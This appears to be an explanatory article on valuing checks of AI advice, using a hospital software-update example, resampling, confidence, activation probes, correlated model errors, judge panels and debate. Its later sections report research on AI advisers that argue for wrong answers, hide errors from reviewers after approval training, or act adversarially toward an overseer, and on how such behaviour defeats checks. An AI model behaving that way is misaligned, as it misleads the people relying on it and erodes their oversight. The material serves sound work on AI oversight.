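Many checks have an adjustable cutoff. An exercise test measures how far a line on the patient's electrocardiogram drops, and the doctor chooses how large a drop to call abnormal. A stricter cutoff misses more disease but raises fewer false alarms, and the primer recommends a strict one when the disease is rare or the treatment dangerous. If a stricter setting made the scanner flag 60% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones, the scanner's value would rise from nothing to $26,600, even though it would catch far fewer faulty updates.

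Such checks can still have value, but only by helping with later decisions. If the manager fully tests a few updates that she is sure to install anyway, she learns how often the AI is wrong, which she needs to know for every later update. Testing a small random sample of updates would probably be enough to find this out.

### Setting the chance that the advice is wrong

The best basis for q is the AI's record on similar questions. Suppose the hospital's records show that 12 of the last 200 updates the AI called safe turned out to be faulty. The estimate of q is then 6%. The AI's overall accuracy would be the wrong figure to use because it also includes cases where the AI advised against installing.

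With only 200 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 10%. At the top of this range, the manager should delay the update if she has no test, so she can't be certain that installing is the right default. But the entire range lies inside the testing zone, so she can be confident about buying the test. Short records with no failures need more caution, because an AI that has been right 50 times out of 50 might still be wrong 6% of the time.

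Without a record, people rely on intuition. The primer says that physicians are supposed to recall similar patients and ask what share had the disease, but that in practice the result is "largely guesswork". Doctors give too much weight to cases that are easy to remember, and they forget how rare a disease is when a patient looks like a textbook case. The primer suggests starting from the published frequency of the disease among similar patients and adjusting it for the individual patient.

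For AI, an overseer might take that starting figure from published benchmarks, which are easy to misread. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in November that, at maximum effort, GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol had one of 55%. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published three weeks earlier, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

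These figures are hallucination rates from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge designed to penalise wrong guesses but not a model's admission that it doesn't know. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not the chance that an answer is wrong.

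An overseer can use one more figure to convert the hallucination rate into something closer to q. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or 4.6% of the total. Setting partial answers aside, about 7% of the answers it gave were therefore wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its net score and 50% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 65% of the questions correctly and 17% incorrectly, so about 21% of the answers it gave were wrong. Claude's answers were thus wrong about three times as often as Gemini's, although its hallucination rate was more than four times as high.

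Even the converted figure applies only to questions like those on the test. On September 30, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon. Four weeks later the firm reported 4% for the same model, because it had replaced the question set, removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones. The firm warns against comparing scores across the two versions. If revising one benchmark can change a model's rate almost fourfold, a general-knowledge score is a poor guide to how often an AI is wrong about hospital software. It might serve as a first guess until the hospital has a few dozen cases of its own.

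### Estimating what a check adds to the evidence already in hand

The value of a check also depends on what the overseer already knows. If the AI reached its judgment by reading the vendor's release notes, having someone read them again will add little. The relevant detection rate is the share of the AI's remaining errors that the check would flag, which is seldom listed in a brochure.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, propose a way to estimate it from logged decisions. For the hospital, the log would contain the AI's verdict on each past update, the result of the check, and whether the update proved faulty. The method has four steps:

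1. Fit a statistical model that predicts faults from the AI's verdict alone.
2. Fit another that predicts faults from the verdict and the check's result together.
3. For each past update, work out which action each model would recommend and what that action would have cost.
4. Average the difference in cost.

The average is the check's added value. It will be close to zero if the check is unrelated to faults, or if the AI's verdict already reflects what the check detects. Guo and colleagues advise testing the fitted models on cases not used to fit them, since a model can otherwise find patterns in pure chance. They also advise making sure that the models' probabilities are well calibrated.

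The log can make the check's detection rate look too high if the hospital investigated only the updates that were flagged, because the faults the check missed may never have come to light. The medical primer describes the same problem in studies where patients get a definitive test mainly when a preliminary one is abnormal. To avoid this, the hospital has to investigate some of the updates that passed as well.

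Guo and colleagues applied their measure to deepfakes, using judgments of real and fake videos collected from 5,524 people in an earlier study. Their baseline was the best possible decisions by someone who knew only how common fakes were. Their maximum was the best possible decisions by someone who also had the AI's predictions, the human judgments and seven features of each video, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value, and the human judgments about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions before making a final judgment, their final judgments carried only about 30%.

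So the people who had the AI's help ended up with less than half of the information in its predictions. The formulas for the value of a check assume that the overseer follows the result whenever doing so would reduce her expected loss, which these people evidently didn't do. A hospital that buys the full test for $15,000 and then lets a senior engineer overrule it on a hunch may get far less than $55,100 of value from it. Writing down beforehand what action will follow each result takes little effort and helps guard against this.

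The study also found that people and the AI relied on different clues. Taking account of a flickering face would have improved people's judgments more than it would have improved the AI's predictions. A check that adds evidence the adviser has overlooked can be worth more than one that improves evidence it has already used.

They tested this idea in an experiment on house prices, giving 421 people one of two AI models with practically the same accuracy. One model used two features of the houses that the researchers had disguised so that people could not interpret them, while the other used only information people could understand. By the researchers' measure, the model with the disguised features had roughly twice as much to add to human judgment. In practice it helped only slightly more, reducing people's average error by 6.2 percentage points compared with 6.0. When the researchers also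 highlighted where the model had information that people lacked, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. An overseer choosing between two equally accurate second opinions should prefer the one with different information, but she may not benefit much unless she can see what is different.

### What to do when the probabilities are missing

Many overseers will object that they have none of these numbers. The hospital may never have counted the AI's mistakes, and nobody has measured the detection rate of its test. A calculation with invented inputs could be worse than a hunch, because it looks precise.

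The usual reply is break-even analysis. The overseer doesn't try to estimate the detection rate but asks how good the check would have to be. Setting the value of the full test equal to its cost and solving for s gives

s = (c + (1 − q)fD) / qL

which is 16,880 / 60,000, or about 28%. The manager may have no idea whether the test catches 80% or 95% of faults, but if she is sure that it catches more than 28%, she should buy it. She can treat the other inputs in the same way. With a false-alarm rate of 10% in place of 2%, the test would need to catch 41%. With the original error rates, it is worth buying as long as a faulty update would cost the hospital more than about $296,000.

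She can set a limit on her spending without knowing q, s or f. Perfect information is worth most at the action threshold, where its value is LD / (L + D). For the hospital that is about $90,900, so no check can be worth more than that.

Break-even analysis also makes a hunch easier to argue with, because a colleague can ask which assumption is behind it. A manager who installs the update untested is acting as if the chance of a fault were below 1.8%, the test caught fewer than 28% of faults, or a crash would cost much less than $1 million.

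The calculation doesn't always settle the question, though. The primer lists 13 studies of how well CT scans show whether lung cancer has spread within the chest, with detection rates from 29% to 95% and false-alarm rates from 2% to 54%. If the hospital's test were that uncertain, its value could be anything from zero to more than $50,000, and the manager could know the break-even point without knowing which side of it she was on. Measured rates also tend to make a new test look better than it is, because researchers often try it on very sick patients and healthy volunteers, who are easy to tell apart. A vendor could similarly make a checking tool look too good by testing it on glaring errors that the vendor had planted.

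Rare disasters are harder still. If the chance that the advice is wrong could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, the break-even point may fall between the two, and the overseer still won't know whether the check is worthwhile. The objection seems right here, and the calculation is probably best used to find which number most needs investigating.

When the losses are unclear, Guo and colleagues suggest comparing two sources of information under a family of scoring rules. Often neither source is better under every rule, but if one is, the overseer can prefer it without specifying exact losses.

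Experience in medicine partly supports the sceptics. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) reports that doctors have not widely used the threshold model, because its thresholds often seem implausibly far from those at which they treat patients. One explanation is that people don't weigh risks the way the theory requires. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that doctors sometimes misapply the model by counting the same thing twice, for example by defining a disease by the very event that the treatment should prevent. The hospital's manager would make a similar mistake if she calculated q from only the updates that cause a crash, and then reduced L because most faults don't cause one. When a calculated threshold is very different from the one experienced people use, it makes sense to look for an error like this, or for a loss that nobody included, before concluding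 that those people are wrong.

### Irreversible losses

The formulas use averages, so they suit a hospital that installs hundreds of updates and can tolerate an occasional bad one. They are less suitable when a single mistake could bankrupt the overseer's organisation or kill someone.

One remedy is to give the worse outcome more weight. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of a treatment by a number that reflects how much the patient minds it compared with the harm of the disease. If the hospital's manager decides that a crash is twice as bad as its dollar cost because it could harm patients, L becomes $2 million and the action threshold falls to 4.8%. With a 6% chance of a fault, she would now delay the update if she could not test it, and the value of the test rises to about $86,100.

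Wang and colleagues proved that when the stakes are high enough, an overseer should refuse without buying an imperfect check. Suppose a faulty update could do $100 million of damage. The 0.3% chance of a fault that remains after a clean test now means an average loss of more than $300,000, while delaying costs at most $100,000. The manager should delay the update whatever the test finds, so the test is worthless again. For this hospital, the test stops being worth its price once the possible loss exceeds about $26 million. Above that level, the manager needs a much better test or a way to limit the damage.

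Limiting the damage can be a better purchase than the test, even at ordinary stakes. Suppose that for $5,000 the hospital's technicians could prepare to restore every machine to its earlier state within an hour, so that a faulty update would cost only $150,000. The average loss from installing would fall from $60,000 to $9,000, making the total $14,000 with the preparation, compared with almost $20,000 with the full test. Once the hospital can undo the installation, the test isn't worth buying, since even perfect information would be worth only $9,000. This works only for losses that technicians can reverse, and an hour without patient records could be long enough to hurt someone.

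Caution can also change which of two checks is worth more. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives an example with two departments of one organisation. The first can do nothing or take a gamble that wins or loses $1,000 with equal chances. The second can have $1,000 for certain or take a gamble with a 90% chance of winning $2,000 and a 10% chance of losing $2,000. If the organisation cares only about averages, learning the outcome in advance is worth $500 for the first gamble and $300 for the second. For a sufficiently cautious organisation the order reverses, because advance knowledge removes the risk of the $2,000 loss. The paper also cites an older result that greater caution does not always make information more valuable, so an overseer can't simply add a margin to the value of every check. It recommends that departments report what they would pay for information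 in money instead of in units of satisfaction, which can rank the same checks differently.

### The cost of delay

The cost of a check includes whatever the overseer loses while she waits for the result. Suppose that the update closes a security hole and that each day of delay costs the hospital an average of $10,000 in losses from attacks. A full test that takes two days then costs $35,000 in total, and its net value falls from $40,100 to $20,100. If the test took more than four days, the manager should install the update untested.

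The wait causes this loss only because she would otherwise have installed the update straight away. If the chance of a fault were 30%, she would not install it without a test, so the two days of testing would cause no extra loss. For the hospital, a two-day test therefore raises the lower limit of the testing zone from 1.8% to 3.9% and leaves the upper limit at 56%.

The manager should estimate D as the cost of waiting until she next reconsiders the update, not the cost of never installing it. If she refuses the update today, she can still install it next week, when other hospitals will have tried it, but she can't undo a crash. If she uses the cost of never installing it, she will set both D and the action threshold too high, and she will install updates that she should have left for a few days.

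## Asking the same AI again, reading its activations, or asking a second model

The cheapest checks on an AI's advice use the same AI or another one. An overseer can ask the adviser the same question again, ask how confident it is, ask it about the opposite claim, read its internal activations, or consult other models. These checks are rarely too expensive to use. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had six leading models answer questions from a folder of financial documents. Even with irrelevant files in the folder, an answer cost only 29 to 81 cents on average, depending on the model. The value of these checks depends on how many of the adviser's mistakes they catch, and an AI often misses a mistake that it, or a similar model, has just made.

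### Asking the same question again

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers in different sessions. In resampling, the overseer asks the question many times, say twenty, and counts how many answers agree. If the hospital's AI calls the update safe in twelve sessions and unsafe in eight, the manager learns that the advice she first received was partly luck. If it calls the update safe all twenty times, she learns much less, because a model that misreads the release notes once may misread them every time.

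*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how far agreement among a model's repeated answers can be trusted. Members of a graduate computer science course asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family hard science and mathematics questions, 50 times each. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate.

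Both models are now old, but a smaller check on newer Claude models gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the 48 science questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model, was wrong on only 20% of the questions where its answers agreed that strongly. Ding notes that a few of the official answers may be wrong, which would make the models look worse than they are.

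Changing the form of the question tests more than repeating it does. When Ding shuffled the four answer options, GPT-4.1 chose the same option each time for only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini for 35%. Some of their earlier consistency had come from the position of the options. The hospital's manager could give the AI the same documents in a different order, or ask whether to delay the update rather than whether to install it.

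Resampling need not take many samples. In Ding's simulations, stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no more errors.

### Asking the AI how confident it is

Asking an AI how confident it is takes almost no effort. Its stated confidence is useful if it tends to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong. It doesn't have to be an accurate probability, because an overseer with a record of past answers can correct it.

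*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was badly overconfident about solving open mathematics problems, but that its confidence was still informative. The model was asked to list open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that turned out to be clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%). When a solved problem was compared with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. The 17 problems that the model rated at 75% or more included four of the nine it solved. Letting the model choose the problems probably made its overconfidence look worse, because a list of problems that seem easy will include many whose difficulty the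 model has underestimated.

On more ordinary questions, calibration differs greatly between models. In Sánchez's experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reported about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. When it had only the relevant documents, it gave all 123 answers at least 90% confidence, so its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated. Its most confident answers averaged 94.5% confidence, and 95% of them were right, though that share fell to 89% when irrelevant files were added. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers because of their wording, so the true gaps between confidence and accuracy may be smaller.

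ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 slightly older models on 200 multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed among four options and always reported 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about as well as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367. The Brier score also rewards models for being right more often, so it doesn't measure calibration alone.

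Results from one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence was strongly related to accuracy overall, but that overconfidence varied with the set of questions. The confidence of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, tracked accuracy better. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on one narrow task, judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence gave no useful sign of whether the answer was right and mostly reflected which model had answered.

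For this reason, the hospital's manager should compare the AI's confidence with its record on updates. Of the 200 past updates that the AI called safe, 12 were faulty. Suppose that it gave less than 90% confidence for 40 of the 200, and that eight of those 40 were faulty. The chance of a fault is then 20% for the less confident group and 2.5% for the rest, so the manager should delay the updates in the less confident group unless she can test them. Over the 200 updates, this avoids eight crashes and causes 32 needless delays. It saves an average of $24,000 per update, and asking the AI how confident it is costs nothing. But if only three of the 40 were faulty, the chance of a fault in that group would be 7.5%, which is below her 9.1% action threshold. She would then install every update anyway, and asking would save nothing.

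### When two models accept the same false claim

A second model can catch mistakes that the first one repeats every time, but only if the second model doesn't make them too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. Its frequency depends on each model's error rate and on the correlation between their errors:

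false agreement = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. The correlation r is zero if the models' mistakes are independent, and it rises as they make the same mistakes more often. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

Suppose two models judge 1,000 false claims, and one wrongly accepts 100 of them while the other wrongly accepts 50. If their errors are independent, they will both accept about five of the same claims. If the more accurate model makes only mistakes that the other also makes, they will both accept the same 50. The number of false claims that both accept can therefore vary tenfold without any change in either model's accuracy.

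The overseer mainly wants to know what share of the adviser's mistakes the second model would catch. The table shows this share with each model as the adviser.

| Overlap between errors | False claims both accept, out of 1,000 | Adviser's mistakes caught (adviser errs on 10%, second model on 5%) | Adviser's mistakes caught (adviser errs on 5%, second model on 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5 | 95% | 90% |
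| Correlation of 0.25 | 21 | 79% | 57% |
| Greatest possible | 50 | 50% | 0% |

In the bottom right cell, the second model rejects 90% of false claims and still catches none of the adviser's mistakes.

### Asking about the opposite claim

An overseer who needs advice doesn't know which claims are false, so they can't measure false agreement directly. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some of it without knowing the answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72", and ask about each one separately. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models both accept both claims, they have made the same mistake.

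The test misses every consistent mistake. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of those ten, they also accept the true claim, and the contradiction reveals the mistake. In the other four, they reject the true claim. These "shared flips" look the same as correct agreement, and Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can measure how common they are from the models' verdicts alone.

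In the experiments, 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters judged claims from five datasets. Many of the models tended to say yes to everything, which makes contradictions common. After the researchers corrected for this, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared, depending on the dataset. The test finds almost no errors in a model that rarely contradicts itself, even though such a model can still be wrong.

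With a single adviser, this check takes one more question. The hospital's manager could open two sessions and ask in one whether the update is compatible with the patient records system, and in the other whether it is incompatible. If the AI says yes both times, she should stop relying on it for this decision. Consistent answers would rule out only one kind of mistake. She must also make sure the two claims can't both be true. "The update is safe to install" and "it would be safer to wait a week" would be a bad pair, since an AI could correctly accept both.

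### Reading the model's activations

A model's activations may contain information about a claim that its answer leaves out. An activation probe tries to recover this information. Gorbett and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. Collect claims that are known to be true or false.
2. Add "Is this claim true? Yes" to each claim, and then "Is this claim true? No", and record the model's activations at the last word of each version.
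3. Find the direction in those numbers that best separates the true claims from the false ones.
4. For a new claim, compute where its activations fall along that direction and accept it if they are on the "true" side.

They tried two ways of finding the direction. One takes the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and the other fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. They then compared pairs of probes with pairs of text answers from the same models, adjusting the cutoffs so that both accepted the same share of claims. False agreement fell from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1% with the first kind of probe, and from 14.5% to 8.8% with the second.

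The probes reduced false agreement mainly because they were more accurate than the text answers, though their errors were just as correlated. In the formula for false agreement, the first kind of probe lowered the part due to individual error rates from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlated errors fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. Probes roughly halved false agreement on a set of popular misconceptions, made no difference on simple factual statements, and in one version did slightly worse on yes-or-no reading questions. Some of their advantage may come from extra training, because the probes had learned from labelled examples and the text answers had not.

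A second probe was a mediocre check on the first. The two disagreed on only about 39% to 43% of the more accurate probe's mistakes, depending on the kind of probe.

Once a probe exists, using it takes very little extra computation, since the model computes the activations anyway. Building one is harder because the overseer needs both a set of claims she already knows to be true or false and access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial AI services usually don't have. A hospital would probably have to ask the AI company to build the probe.

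Those labelled claims should also come from the overseer's own field. Gorbett and colleagues trained a classifier to find false claims among those both probes had accepted. On data like its training data, it ranked a false claim above a true one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On new datasets, the figure fell to about 64%, and in some cases it did worse than guessing.

A simpler method, which needs no further labels, is to start with the accepted claims closest to the probes' cutoffs. An overseer could do this when people have time to review only a few claims. Of all the claims that both probes accepted, 10% were false, but among the tenth of them closest to the cutoffs, 23% were false.

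### Whether to use a model from another company

Using a model from a different company, the usual advice for getting an independent second opinion, helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time across 71 models, while random choices would have matched only a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Accurate models tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

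Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group, adjusting for chance agreement.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of the answers from Meta's Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better, getting 51% right against the smaller Qwen model's 41%. A manager who takes advice from a Qwen model therefore has reason to be wary of using another Qwen model to review it.

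Gorbett and colleagues measured how much an overseer gains by pairing models from different families. With the first kind of probe, this lowered the correlation between the models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the second kind, false agreement was slightly higher for pairs from different families (8.9%) than for pairs from the same family (8.4%). Correlated errors account for only about half of false agreement, so a modest fall in correlation has little effect on the total. False agreement varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%, so an overseer would do much better to measure it in a few specific pairs than to choose models by family.

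She could also choose a less capable model because its mistakes are different, but it may reject good advice. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that an AI judge underrates models more accurate than itself, since it marks their right answers wrong whenever it would have answered incorrectly. It also overrates less accurate models, because it accepts the wrong answers it shares with them. If the adviser is the strongest model available, a weaker reviewer may raise too many false alarms to be worth using.

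### How many votes a panel of models is worth

If one extra model is an imperfect check, it seems natural to ask several and take a vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much evidence such a panel provides with a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are independent (r = 0), but as only one vote if they all make the same mistakes (r = 1).

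Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, two models are equivalent to 1.4 votes and five to 2.0, and adding more models can never raise the total above 2.6.

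When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine equally accurate models with independent errors would all have been wrong on less than one. The vote still helped to separate easy cases from hard ones, because accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one model disagreed.

The panel did not reliably beat its best single judge. It scored 72.0% on this dataset against the best judge's 71.8%, but on two others it scored lower, with 77.7% against 84.2% and 88.7% against 91.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes hardly helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar. An overseer who has enough past cases to identify the best judge may as well use that judge alone.

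Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators are worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison probably favors the humans, because the estimate uses ten labels drawn at random from the 100 that each item received, which disrupts any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes throughout. The humans also defined the right answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found similar losses on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. They made ten judges by prompting five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, in two styles each. The ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Three of the leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but together were worth only about 1.4 votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

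Some of this overlap could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good judges will all be marked wrong on an item whose official answer is wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested for this by changing up to 10% of the official answers at random, and the average correlation among the ten small judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges were wrong more than a third of the time, while the three leading models were wrong on only 7% to 9% of items, so a few bad answers in the key could explain much more of the leading models' overlap.

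Adding five small judges to a panel of six leading models made the panel's errors more independent, raising its number of effective votes (a measure of independence) from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. A panel of independent but inaccurate judges can still be less accurate than one good judge.

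The measure can also miss a serious problem. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the official answers on up to a fifth of the items so that judges known to favour answers because of their position would tend to be wrong together. The panel's majority decisions became less reliable, but by this measure its worth rose from 3.4 votes to 6.0.

### What the second model is worth to the hospital

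The hospital's manager can pay $1,000 for a second model to review the update. Suppose it wrongly flags 10% of sound updates. By the formula for the value of a check, on average those false alarms cost $9,400 and the review prevents losses equal to $60,000 times the model's detection rate.

| Share of the first AI's missed faults that the second model catches | Value of the review | Net value |
|---|---|---|
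| 15.7% or less | 0 | −1.0 |
| 30% | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 13.6 |
| 70% | 32.6 | 31.6 |

(Amounts are in thousands of dollars.)

Even a fairly poor second model is worth paying for here, because its review costs only $1,000. If it caught about 40% of the missed faults, roughly as many as the second probe did for Gorbett and colleagues, the manager would gain $13,600 on average from the review. It would have to catch about 84% to match the full test's net value of $40,100.

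The manager needs the second model's detection rate on the first AI's mistakes, but the vendor is likely to advertise a different figure. Suppose that out of 100 faulty updates, the first AI detects 80 and labels the other 20 safe. The second model detects 85 of the 100, and the vendor truthfully advertises a detection rate of 85%. If those 85 consist of 79 that the first AI also detected and only six of the 20 that it missed, the second model's detection rate on the first AI's mistakes is 30%. Using the advertised rate, the manager would value the review at $41,600, when it is worth $8,600.

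She can estimate this rate from the hospital's records by giving the second model the 12 faulty updates that the first AI called safe. If it flags eight of them, the true rate is probably between 39% and 86%. The review pays for itself at any rate above about 17%, so she should buy it. If it flags only three, the plausible range is 9% to 53%, and she would need more cases to be sure. She also has to test it on a sample of sound updates that the first AI called safe, since a model that flags everything would catch all 12 faults.

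The faults in this trial should be more recent than the second model's training data, and the model should have no internet access. Otherwise the model may flag an update based on news reports of the crash, and no such reports will exist for the update she has to decide on tonight.

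## Debate and cross-examination when the AI may be arguing for a wrong answer

The mistakes considered so far were accidents, such as misreading the release notes for a software update, and the AI did not try to hide them. Other AIs may give whatever answer the overseer is most likely to accept, either because they have goals of their own or because their developers trained them on human approval. Such an AI can leave out the evidence that would expose a mistake. The detection rate of a check then also depends on what the AI does to get past it.

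An AI can argue for a wrong answer without any intent to deceive. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval concentrates an AI's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an AI makes 60 obvious mistakes and 40 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the subtle ones. She catches 62% of them overall. After training on her approval, the AI avoids 50 of the obvious mistakes. She now catches 17 of the remaining 50, or 34%, although she works as carefully as before. The AI makes half as many mistakes, but the number she misses has fallen only from 38 to 33.

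An overseer who relies on the old detection rate will overvalue the check. For example, the hospital's manager would gain nothing from a second model's review if the first AI's choice of evidence limited it to catching 15.7% or less of the missed faults. Giving the second model the vendor's original documents instead of the first AI's summary reduces this influence.

### How far to trust an adviser that may be misaligned

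Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out how to use advice from an AI that may be misaligned. In their model, the AI reports honestly with a known probability and otherwise says whatever would hurt the overseer most. The overseer wants the policy with the best guaranteed result. They prove that if she has only two options and no information of her own, she should nearly always either follow every recommendation or ignore the AI.

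The hospital's manager could calculate which of these applies. Suppose that out of every 100 updates, an honest AI would call 80 safe, of which 6% are faulty, and 20 unsafe, of which 60% are faulty. Without advice, the manager would delay all of them. If she follows an honest AI, she installs the 80 safe ones and saves an average of $34,000 on each compared with delaying, or $2.72 million. If she follows a hostile AI that swaps the labels, she installs the 20 unsafe ones and loses an average of $560,000 on each, or $11.2 million. Following the AI is worthwhile only if the probability that it is honest exceeds 11.2 / (11.2 + 2.72), or about 80%.

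In decisions like this one, the required probability is always at least 50%. It is higher when the possible loss from bad advice and the possible gain from good advice are very different in size.

An overseer who can respond by degrees, for instance by choosing how many machines to update first, can trust the AI partially. On a true-or-false question, Dworczak and Smolin find that she should accept the AI's stated probability within a certain range and treat anything more extreme as the nearest end of that range. They suggest that a radiologist could use an AI's moderate estimates of cancer risk as reported, but require a further test or another reader before acting on a near-certain one. The range widens as the AI becomes more likely to be honest.

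The 80% threshold is probably too strict for a real hospital, since few misaligned AIs would be trying to damage it as much as possible. The manager also has no obvious way to estimate how likely her AI is to be honest. But in the model she cannot verify what the AI tells her, and debate and questioning are attempts to let her do so.

### How consultancy and debate work

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested both consultancy and debate for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their version of consultancy has three steps:

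1. The researchers give one AI, the consultant, a statement to defend. It may be true or false.
2. The consultant argues for the statement and the judge asks it questions, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The judge chooses between that statement and a rival one.

Debate adds an opponent:

1. Two copies of the same AI receive opposing statements, one true and one false.
2. Both write an opening argument of up to 100 words, without seeing the other's.
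3. In two further rounds, each reads what the other has written so far and replies.
4. The judge reads the transcript, chooses the statement she believes is true and says how confident she is.

In another version, called interactive debate, the judge can also ask questions after each round.

The case for debate is that refuting a lie should be easier than telling a convincing one. If a consultant tells a hospital manager that the vendor tested an update on her patient records system, she may not think to ask which version of the system the vendor used. An opponent can point out that the vendor tested the update on version 8 but the hospital runs version 7, which she can confirm in a minute.

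Early experiments gave mixed results. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, they showed that it could help a judge with limited information classify images. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. A year later Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same arrangement with science-fiction stories, and human judges did better than AI judges under every procedure. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tested judges who had the same information as the debaters, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from debaters revealing parts of the hidden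 text.

### What 507 human judgments showed

Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft, and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. They did not hide any text, and they collected 507 judgments from people recruited online. About half the participants started with a correct general belief about the subject and half with a false one, so the researchers could see whether debate corrected or misled people.

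The table shows the share of correct choices before and after each procedure. Guessing would give 50%. The AI judges in the table received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge and procedure | Before | After | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | Yes |
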